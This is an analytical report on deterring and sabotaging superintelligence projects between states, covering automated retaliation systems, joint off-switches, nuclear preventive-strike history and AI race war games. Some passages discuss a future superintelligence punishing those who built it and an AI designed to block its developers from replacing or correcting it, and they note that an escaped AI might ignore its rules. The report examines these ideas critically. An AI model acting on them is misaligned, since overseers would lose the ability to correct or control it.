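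A low voting threshold can make a response likely even if no single member has promised one. Suppose there are 20 members, each with a 40 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous project, and they decide independently. If stopping it takes six votes, the chance of a response is about 87 percent. If it takes a majority of eleven, the chance is only 13 percent. The lower threshold would also make mistakes more common. If each member had a 20 percent chance of voting against a harmless project, the six-vote rule would shut it down about one time in five, while majority rule almost never would. In practice members would influence one another, and a superpower could frighten several of them at once, so the real difference between the rules might be smaller.

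Manheim suggested in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (October 2026) that the punishment could come from the superintelligence itself. He wants a widely endorsed public agreement that anyone who breaks a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence with roughly human values would learn of this agreement, perhaps from its training data, and might then punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them.

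This punishment requires no action from any government, but it isn't automatic, because it would depend on the judgement of a system that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 15 if punished. It should refrain only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above two in three. A government that expected its engineers to build an obedient system would put the chance far lower.

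Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for broadly accepted promises would be untrustworthy, and that building one would be self-defeating. That might worry a cautious government, but a reckless one would probably find an AI that obeyed its orders more trustworthy than one that might punish it. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally". The agreement also couldn't stop a dangerous project, since the punishment would come after the superintelligence existed.

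### What had governments declared by December 2026?

As far as the public record shows, by December 2026 no government had declared that it would sabotage a foreign superintelligence project, and none had declared a specific policy of retaliating for sabotage of its own project.

Some general doctrines come close to committing governments to retaliate, but all of them leave the response to the governments' judgement. In 2011 the United States announced that it would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as it would to any other threat, by military force if necessary. NATO's position on cyberattacks and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review could also cover an attack on AI data centres.

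There was even less on the preventive side. Since 2018, American military strategy has included disrupting malicious cyber activity "at its source", which can mean acting inside foreign networks before an attack. But this policy targets hackers, and training an AI model isn't a cyberattack.

International law gives governments one reason not to announce that they would sabotage a rival's project. The United Nations Charter prohibits the threat of force as well as its use, and a threat is generally unlawful if carrying it out would be. A state can use force in self-defence, but many lawyers would deny that this covers bombing a data centre before anyone had attacked. Scher and colleagues try to address this with an agreement in which members recognise in advance that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Without such an agreement, a government that announced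 a MAIM policy would have to defend its legality alone.

A government could instead warn its rival in private. The warning wouldn't appear in the public record, and the rival's leaders might take it seriously. But voters wouldn't know about it, so the government could drop the threat without facing political consequences at home.

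## Could machines make the response automatic?

A government that doesn't trust itself to carry out a threat could build a device to do it. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine" buried deep underground and connected to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there, a computer would destroy all human life. In the two-move game described earlier, such a machine would remove the threatener's option to concede.

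Kahn did not recommend building a doomsday machine, though it had several of the qualities he wanted in a deterrent. It would be frightening and persuasive, and no appeal could stop it from responding. But nobody could control it, and if deterrence failed even once, through malice or a mistake, it would kill everyone it was meant to protect.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The nearest real case is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. It used command missiles that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes a test in November 1984 in which a command missile relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched.

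Podvig (2025) explains the steps in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but didn't order one. A reserve command post could then give the order itself if it confirmed nuclear explosions and found that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre.

Accounts differ on who or what would make the final decision. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, wrote that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in the bunker. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate.

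Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave another account in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of another general, and it "was never realized". Podvig also cites Soviet documents showing that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode.

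Perimeter's command missiles were certainly real, but a human probably always made the final decision. If so, the system delegated that decision to officers who had just lost their government and might have had little reason to hold back. Unlike Kahn's machine, Perimeter also had a calming effect, because leaders who knew their forces could retaliate without them had less reason to launch on a radar warning and could wait for actual explosions.

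Perimeter could not deter anyone who hadn't heard of it. Suppose American planners thought there was a 10 percent chance of retaliation after an attack that killed the Soviet leaders, and Perimeter raised the real chance to 90 percent. As long as it was secret, they would still have based their decision on 10 percent. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect the system, later told Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity".

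According to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a crisis and telling the United States, but the idea never won enough support among the leadership. The Americans might not have believed them anyway. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the promise met with considerable scepticism.

### Do automated threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when a machine would carry it out. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically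 if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference |
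| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39 percent either way | 9 points lower with automation |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 percent of the others. But 42 to 47 percent of participants supported defying Putin, so automation was far from decisive.

The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If uncertainty was the reason, the computer worked less as a commitment than as a threat that leaves something to chance.

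The public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, by about 13 points in the first study, while the politicians saw no clear difference. This fear could help the threatener, since a rival may give way to avoid an accident, but it could also make a government reluctant to build the system.

*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the research, compares these explicit threats with a vaguer one that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the vague one. The automated threat also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending than the vague threat did. But the published version found no significant difference on these questions between the automated threat and the explicit threat under Putin's control. Most of this backlash may therefore come from making an explicit nuclear threat,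 whether or not it is automated.

The experiments don't test what may be the hardest step, convincing a rival that the machine exists. Schwartz and Horowitz discuss this problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). A government wouldn't want to share the computer code, because the rival might find a weakness in it. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a machine that didn't exist would still deter a rival who believed in it, with no risk of malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz regard automated launch systems as extremely dangerous and don't want any country to build one. They worry that the modest advantages they found might tempt a government that was losing a war to do so.

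### What would set off an automatic response in an AI race?

A state might use such a machine to protect its own AI project from sabotage. In an earlier example, the owner of a project could deter sabotage only if the saboteur thought the chance of retaliation was above 60 percent. Suppose the saboteur thinks the owner's leaders would retaliate 30 percent of the time, while a machine would always do so. The saboteur will be deterred if it thinks there is more than about a 43 percent chance that the machine exists and is switched on. The owner therefore has to make its claim to have built the machine fairly plausible, but doesn't have to prove it.

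The machine would then need to recognise sabotage. A nuclear explosion produces light, radiation and a shock wave that sensors can measure, whereas a failed training run may have an ordinary cause. The machine would also have to identify the attacker, which Kahn's device did not need to do because it was going to kill everyone.

A machine that automatically sabotaged a rival's project would have a harder task. It would have to detect fully automated AI research inside another country's laboratories, where even invited experts have struggled to interpret the evidence. The rival could also search its networks for the machine's access and remove it.

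Automation also weakens assurance, the promise that a rival will be safe if it complies. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that handing decisions to AI may make a threat more credible if the rival can see that this has happened. But the rival has less reason to comply if it doubts that anyone can call off the response.

Automatic nuclear systems could make MAIM more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on the American think tank's 2023 crisis games, warns that attacks on a rival's military networks might blind that rival and set off a "dead-hand" escalation. Severe sabotage of AI projects could have a similar effect if it cut power or communications that nuclear forces also used. Perimeter required evidence of nuclear explosions as well as lost communications, but a cruder system might respond to lost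 communications alone. CSIS doubts that any senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm during a crisis.

### Who would hold a joint off-switch?

Rivals could instead agree in advance on a way to stop each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "multilateral maiming (joint off-switches)" and mention it as one way to make MAIM more stable. It is the cooperative counterpart of sabotage, as verification is of espionage. The passage doesn't explain who would hold the switch or what would justify using it.

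There are several possibilities, and each has an obvious weakness:

| What it takes to stop a project | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Both governments agree | The government that is racing can refuse |
| Either government decides alone | It can stop harmless work to gain an advantage |
| An international body decides | A superpower may pressure or ignore it |
| Either government stops renewing its permission for the chips to run | A quarrel or a technical fault can stop everything |

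Under the last design, a project would shut down by default when its permission to run expired. A government that wanted to stop its rival would only have to do nothing, and a threat to do nothing is much easier to believe than a threat to launch missiles. The rival would have the last chance to avoid a shutdown, by satisfying the other government before the permission expired.

The trigger could be something inspectors can measure, such as an unapproved training run above an agreed size, or a refusal to admit inspectors. Tampering with the switch could be another trigger. Tampering would be a clearer red line for the two governments than fully automated research, and probably an earlier one, because a state that wanted to race would have to disable the switch first. The other government would then have a warning, but would again have to rely on ordinary sabotage.

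Consent makes the threat more credible because it reduces the harm that the response does to the government carrying it out. In an earlier example, a missile attack had an 80 percent chance of preventing a loss of 40 but carried an expected loss of 60, so a government free to choose wouldn't launch it. Suppose an agreed switch is just as likely to work, but using it brings a loss of only 5 because the rival has accepted in advance that this isn't an act of war. Using the switch would avert an expected loss of 32, so the government would want to use it. Racing would then be worth −2 to the rival, so the rival would have no reason to start.

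But a government would lose so little by using the switch that it might abuse it, for example by stopping a rival's commercial AI services before a trade negotiation. One remedy would be a switch that always stopped both countries' projects. If a government would lose 10 by stopping its own project, it wouldn't use the switch for a commercial gain of 5, but it would still use it to avert a loss of 32. The leading country would lose more from a shutdown, so it might refuse to join.

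Much of the necessary technology is still only a proposal. Operators can shut down their own data centres, and some AI chips can already prove what software they are running. Hendrycks and colleagues treat adding location tracking to chips through a firmware update as a manageable technical problem. They describe AI inspectors that could check a data centre without revealing its secrets as "speculative but increasingly plausible". A joint off-switch would also have to resist a government that held the chips and had years to take them apart. It would not affect chips that a country had made without the switch or hidden from inspectors.

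Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them. A switch that both governments controlled would be fairer than a secret American one, but hackers would have just as much reason to look for it.

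### Can an AI's specification bind its owner?

Superintelligence might be less frightening to other countries if it refused to be used against them. This is the idea behind Delaney's suggestion that American AI systems refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. The rule would go into the models' specifications, which set out how developers want their models to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications, but they can revise them.

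The limit would commit the United States to restraint and so reduce China's reason to attack. In an earlier example, the saboteur attacked only if it was more than 62.5 percent sure of the danger. If China thought there was at least a 37.5 percent chance that the limit would hold and remove the danger, it would be better off not attacking. But the limit would not protect against an AI that had escaped human control, since it might ignore the limit along with its other rules.

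China would have a lot to verify. The published specification might not be the one the developers used, and a model trained on it might not follow it reliably. A model that refused during an inspection might behave differently later, or its owner might retrain it. The United States could also keep another model in a secret data centre. Inspectors with enough access to rule all this out might be able to steal the model. AI inspectors might reduce that risk, but both governments would first have to agree on who should build them and trust that nobody had tampered with them.

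Unlike an ordinary promise, a rule built into the AI might still bind the United States after the country became dominant, provided nobody could remove the rule. A government might refuse to build in the rule because it would be permanent. Helping to overthrow a government would be hard to define exactly, and it is unclear whether it would include planning sanctions or giving dissidents a secure way to communicate. An American president might also worry that the AI would refuse to help in a war that China had started.

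Delaney's AI would also have to block any replacement that lacked the rule. This is even more troublesome because the AI would have to resist its own developers, who might be trying to correct a dangerous mistake. If the developers kept a way to override it, China would have to trust whoever held the override.

The United States might leave China alone even without such a drastic limit. Delaney points out that even a dominant America could decide that overthrowing the Chinese government wasn't worthwhile. America would lose trade with China and divert resources from its own growth, and a few surviving Chinese missiles could still threaten its cities. Relying on this calculation would be very risky for China, but if China found the argument plausible, it would need less reassurance from the specification.

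### How often would the machine be wrong?

Suppose a detector checks every week for a forbidden AI project and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks. Over ten years it makes 520 checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 41 percent.

Most alarms would also be false if real violations were rare. Suppose the chance that a violation begins is one in 10,000 each week, or about 5 percent over ten years, and the detector catches 95 percent of violations in the week they begin. Each week, the chance of a correct alarm is about 0.0095 percent and the chance of a false one is about 0.1 percent, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real. To keep the chance of a false alarm over ten years below 1 percent, the detector could give a false alarm no more than once in about 52,000 weekly checks.

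If a second detector failed independently of the first and both had to sound the alarm, the chance of a false alarm over ten years would fall to about one in 2,000, though the pair would also miss more real violations. But detectors that share equipment can fail together. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) describes one such failure, in which a faulty 47-cent computer chip sent false reports of Soviet missiles to several American command centres. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and, seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. The same fault caused another alert three days later.

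Routine alarms were far more common. In 1979 and 1980, between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year led American command centres to hold a conference call about a possible missile threat. Fewer than 100 a year looked as though they might threaten North America, and none was an attack.

A person who checks the alarms can prevent many mistakes. If they caught nine out of ten false alarms from the single AI detector, the chance of a mistaken response over ten years would fall from 41 percent to about 5 percent. But this restores the human discretion that the machine was meant to remove. It also isn't a complete safeguard. Podvig notes that the officers in 1980 could see from satellite and radar data that no missiles were coming, yet still gave weight to the faulty display and followed their checklists. He thinks a display from an AI that nobody fully understood could be even harder to dismiss.

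How much false alarms matter depends on what the machine does. If 9 percent of alarms are real and the response has an 80 percent chance of preventing a loss of 40, responding to an alarm averts an expected loss of about 2.9. This could justify automatically pausing a training run for a few days if the pause caused a loss of 1, but not launching a missile attack that caused a loss of 60. Automation therefore suits mild, reversible responses, which governments would find easiest to carry out anyway.

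### What have governments promised about nuclear weapons?

Schwartz and Horowitz write that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, while Russia has not. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping informally agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz called for a legally binding agreement that would include more nuclear powers. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think a formal promise would give states more to lose by cheating.

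Podvig notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a massive air or missile attack, without waiting for explosions. People would still make the launch decision, though they would depend heavily on their warning systems.

The other countries' pledges don't remove that dependence, because people who make the final decision may still rely on computers to detect an attack. The pledges also apply only to nuclear weapons, so they would not stop a government from automating a cyberattack on a rival's data centres.

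## What do past preventive strikes and war games show?

In every known preventive attack on a nuclear programme, people gave the order and could have chosen not to. These attacks are the closest precedents for MAIM, because no government has openly attacked a rival's AI research to keep the rival from getting ahead.

| Attack | Earlier threats | Had the target stopped? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
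| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | General warnings, with no stated trigger | No | Disputed, and the raid may have spurred Iraq's weapons work |
| Israel bombs Syria's al-Kibar reactor, September 2007 | None about this reactor | No | Apparently permanent |
| The Stuxnet worm damages Iranian centrifuges, around 2009 | Air strikes, but not a cyberattack | No | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years |
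| Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Air strikes, repeatedly and in public | No | Early estimates ran from a few months to two years |

### Who decided to attack, and when?

In October 1980, Israel's cabinet approved an attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin scheduled a raid for the following May, then called it off after the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, found out and wrote to object. Israeli jets carried out the raid four weeks later. Begin declared only afterwards that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine.

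In 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was secretly building a reactor with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, because his intelligence agencies couldn't confirm that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, and proposed diplomacy instead. Israel then bombed it alone. The two allies had much the same evidence and both opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they decided differently. Syria could not have predicted which one would attack just from knowing what each had at stake.

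Both raids had a natural deadline, because bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material. Israel could not keep waiting for better intelligence or more talks, which protected it from the repeated delay described earlier. An AI project has no obvious equivalent, since the danger of bombing a data centre changes little from month to month.

Israel and the United States had threatened Iran for two decades. In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader proposing talks and reportedly allowed two months for a deal. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after 60 days of talks had run out and two days before the next round. On 19 June the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. American bombers struck three days later. Trump could say he had kept to his deadline, but nothing had obliged him to, and he had reportedly held Israel back earlier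 that spring.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. Its designers hid its effects so that Iranian engineers would blame faulty equipment. Iran therefore learned nothing from it about red lines or resolve while it was working. Any value it had as a threat came after outside researchers exposed it in 2010.

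### How much time did the attacks buy?

The Osirak raid destroyed the reactor, and France never rebuilt it. But Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, and its nuclear staff grew from a few hundred to about 7,000 over the decade. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid, and that the attack turned this into a determined programme. Defenders of the raid reply that without it Iraq might have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the raid, but Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

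The strike on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Syria bulldozed the site, didn't retaliate, and as far as anyone knows never tried to build another. It had depended on foreign help for a single reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

The Stuxnet worm probably destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. David Abecassis of MIRI puts the damage at only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. Some American officials thought it had delayed Iran by a year and a half or more, while outside analysts pointed out that the targeted plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising. The attack showed that a state can damage a closely guarded project without starting a war. It also made Iran more careful, and the United States later blamed Iranian hackers for a wave of attacks on American banks.

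The dispute over the 2025 strikes began within days. Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites, a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

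They had also lost track of the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, typically to about 90 percent. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran had still not said what had happened to this stock. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at a nuclear power plant that the bombing had not damaged.

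By then the United States and Israel had fought a second war against Iran. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (April 2026), but seven months later inspectors still could not account for the uranium. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to advance towards a weapon. But a former adviser to the supreme leader was talking about enriching uranium to 90 percent, supposedly for propulsion.

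Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections. History partly supports them, because Iran accepted unusually thorough inspections in 2015 while facing sanctions and the possibility of attack. But actual bombing led Iran to refuse to let inspectors return to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. A deputy foreign minister suggested that their visits might help the United States judge how well its weapons had worked. Without those inspections, the attackers could no longer tell how much time they had gained.

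An attack on an AI project could have the same weakness. Bombs might destroy the chips, but the researchers' knowledge would survive, and so might copies of the trained model stored elsewhere. The chips could take longer to replace than Iran's centrifuges did, though, because Iran makes its own centrifuges and very few countries can make advanced AI chips.

### Did any of the threats work?

All four targets were pressing ahead when they were attacked, as almost any target would be, because nobody needs to attack a programme that has stopped. Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear weapon and fear of attack dissuades 12 of them. The other eight go ahead, and their enemies attack four. A historian who studied only the attacks would find four threats that all failed, although fear of attack had dissuaded 60 percent of the governments.

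A few nuclear programmes may have stopped or slowed because governments feared attack. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted work on designing a nuclear weapon in late 2003, months after the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003. Both governments had other motives, including sanctions and, in Iran's case, the recent exposure of its secret facilities.

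Iran may also have respected an unusually precise red line. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a line across it. He said Iran must not complete the stage of enrichment that would leave it a short step from a weapon. Analysts took this to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Over the next year Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of it into a form suited to reactor fuel. But Iran had begun converting uranium before the speech, so the red line may not have been the reason.

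If the line did work, it did so as Schelling would have predicted, because it was a number that inspectors could check. But Iran could still advance in other ways. It installed more centrifuges, and in 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal, it began enriching to 60 percent.

Throughout this time Iran stopped short of building a bomb. The American director of national intelligence told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. Israel disagreed about how close Iran was, and attacked. Iran's leaders would struggle to see what they had gained by restraint. This problem of assurance would be worse with AI, because a state that had stopped just short of fully automated research would look much like one that was about to begin it.

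### When the target could hit back

None of these targets could retaliate as a nuclear great power could. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria was weak. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in June 2025, but it retaliated against the United States with a single salvo at a base in Qatar, and gave advance notice.

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, compiled a dataset of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear programme. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. An American official could say that all three conditions apply to China. But the dataset covers only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it can't show how much a nuclear arsenal would discourage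 an attacker.

The attacks that governments considered and rejected are more helpful. American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though the United States had a huge advantage in weapons and feared what a nuclear China would do. China tested its first bomb a month later.

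In the 1980s India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan signaled that it would attack Indian reactors in return. India did not attack, and in 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

North Korea had no usable nuclear weapon in 1994, but it had artillery within range of Seoul. The Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon and expected that a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments made a deal that froze the reactor for about eight years. Fear of an American attack may have helped bring about the freeze, but North Korea also received fuel and other benefits in exchange. It secretly pursued enrichment while the deal lasted. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since.

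The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is probably the closest match to MAIM's two nuclear-armed rivals. After deadly border clashes, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and one asked an American diplomat how Washington would react. China already had the bomb but few means of delivering it. Its leaders were alarmed enough to put their forces on alert and return to border talks, but they kept their nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had left itself free to decide whether to attack, and it chose not to.

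Mazarr doubts that hundreds of AI-related sites could be hit without nuclear weapons. American forces hit many times that number of targets in Iran, so it is possible against a weaker country. China has far better defences and could strike back at American cities. The historical cases suggest that the threat of retaliation would matter at least as much as the number of targets, because it discouraged attacks even on single sites within easy reach.

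### Drones against data centres

In March 2026, during the fighting with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app lost services. The attacks disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region, more than Amazon had designed its storage service there to withstand.

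This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are fragile. A few drones caused serious damage through fire, power loss and the water used to put the fires out. But Amazon was able to advise customers to move their work to other regions. A frontier training run would be harder to move, because it needs many advanced chips close together.

The attacks are much weaker evidence about escalation. The war had already begun, whereas a government that bombed a rival's best AI cluster in peacetime would be starting the conflict. The data centres also mostly served ordinary businesses in countries that hosted American forces, and the public record doesn't show that anyone struck them to slow down AI research.

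### What do players do in an AI race?

No superintelligence race has yet led to open sabotage between great powers, so researchers have used games to explore such a race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 runs of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Most runs had 8 to 12 players, though those at conferences had 20 to 60. The players split into four teams, normally the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, in public or in secret. A facilitator then determines the outcome, sometimes by rolling dice.

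In "quite a few games", the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced level of AI. For example, China and the Chinese company Tencent might launch a joint cyberattack on the American company Alphabet. Safety-minded governments sometimes launched physical attacks when companies on the other side seemed to be neglecting safety, and China did this more often. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed AI progress and made the world less stable, but did not stop the research.

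These results fit MAIM's forecast that states will want to sabotage a rival that is about to win. They offer less support for deterrence, because the leaders kept racing. Talks near the end of a game usually produced no arrangement that satisfied both governments. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, someone often cheated. The facilitators finished much more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

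Abecassis reports similar behaviour in two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development, though he calls his sample limited and doesn't say how many games it includes.

Another exercise, "Optimal China", gave China a highly competent government that regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts would. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AI systems won easily even though missiles at one point destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. Losing those data centres made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because each month's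 output was now a larger share of the remaining computing power.

China struggled mainly because it had little to offer an America that was ahead and didn't fear losing control. In an earlier game with a similar scenario, the United States was the cautious and competent government. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. This contrast suggests that a threat's success may depend heavily on which country makes it, but each version was run only once. One person involved in the exercise also thought that China could have done better by pushing harder for a deal early on.

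### Would officials agree on a response?

The RAND exercises were a closer simulation of how a government would decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants prepare advice for the president under a simulated national security adviser. They first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for the government's support.

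Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement.

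They all faced the same crisis, so their advice depended on what they already believed about AGI. A foreign government trying to predict an American response would therefore have to know which advisers the president would listen to. This unpredictability is one of Schelling's sources of chance. It may make a rival cautious, but it leaves the rival with little idea which actions would provoke an attack.

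Knowing whom to blame is another difficulty. In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times with a simulated committee of the president's top security officials. Identifying the attacker was key to shaping the response. This fits the view that a victim of covert sabotage would hesitate to retaliate, but it doesn't show for how long.

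### How much weight can the games bear?

An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, distinguishes games for teaching or exploration from analytic games, which researchers design like experiments and run many times to test a hypothesis. It argues that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why they made their decisions. By that standard, Intelligence Rising and Optimal China are good sources of ideas about what might go wrong but poor evidence of how likely it is.

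Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. Three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran all 43 games and wrote up their own impressions. They had filled in a standard record of events for only 17 games. Many players came from groups already concerned about the dangers of AI, and the game was partly meant to raise awareness of those dangers. But at least 39 games included an expert in AI or its governance, which should have made the players' choices more realistic.

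The finding that sabotage slows AI without stopping it needs particularly careful interpretation. In Intelligence Rising, a player can choose to attack a rival's chip supply, but the facilitator decides how much damage the attack does. If every facilitator believes that such attacks only cause delays, they will only cause delays in the games, however many are played. The games are better evidence about whether people would try sabotage, because the players make that choice themselves.

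The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. Even if sabotage never halted a project in ten perfectly realistic and independent games, the true chance of a halt could still be as high as 26 percent. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in 20.

These accounts also don't compare games in which a government announced a MAIM policy at the start with games in which it didn't. Players often attacked late, when a rival was about to win, and the rival may not have expected it. Testing deterrence would require telling only some leaders about the threat in advance and counting how many in each group slowed down. Testing commitment would also require some of the threatening teams to give up the option not to attack.

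Researchers ran a game of roughly this kind about nuclear crises, with 580 players in 115 teams. They varied only what each team knew about cyber weaknesses in its own nuclear command system and about its ability to exploit weaknesses in the enemy's. The most dangerous behaviour came from teams that were confident they could disable the enemy's system, rather than from teams that feared for their own. The confident teams were more inclined to put nuclear forces on alert or attack the enemy's weapons.

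Some players also trusted that they could make up for their own weaknesses by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. The researchers concluded that this confidence increased the danger of an unintended nuclear war. The result is a warning for MAIM, which encourages governments to prepare cyberattacks on their rivals, although the players were not protecting or attacking AI projects. A government that trusted those preparations might be more willing both to carry out its threat and to take risks it had misjudged.

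## What does binding oneself cost, and what are the alternatives?

A commitment works only if the other side knows about it and can still give way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The one who swerves is humiliated, but a crash is far worse for both. A driver who can't swerve will win if the other driver knows this and can still swerve. Herman Kahn described a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver risks a crash if the opponent isn't looking or has just thrown out a steering wheel too.

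### When both sides commit

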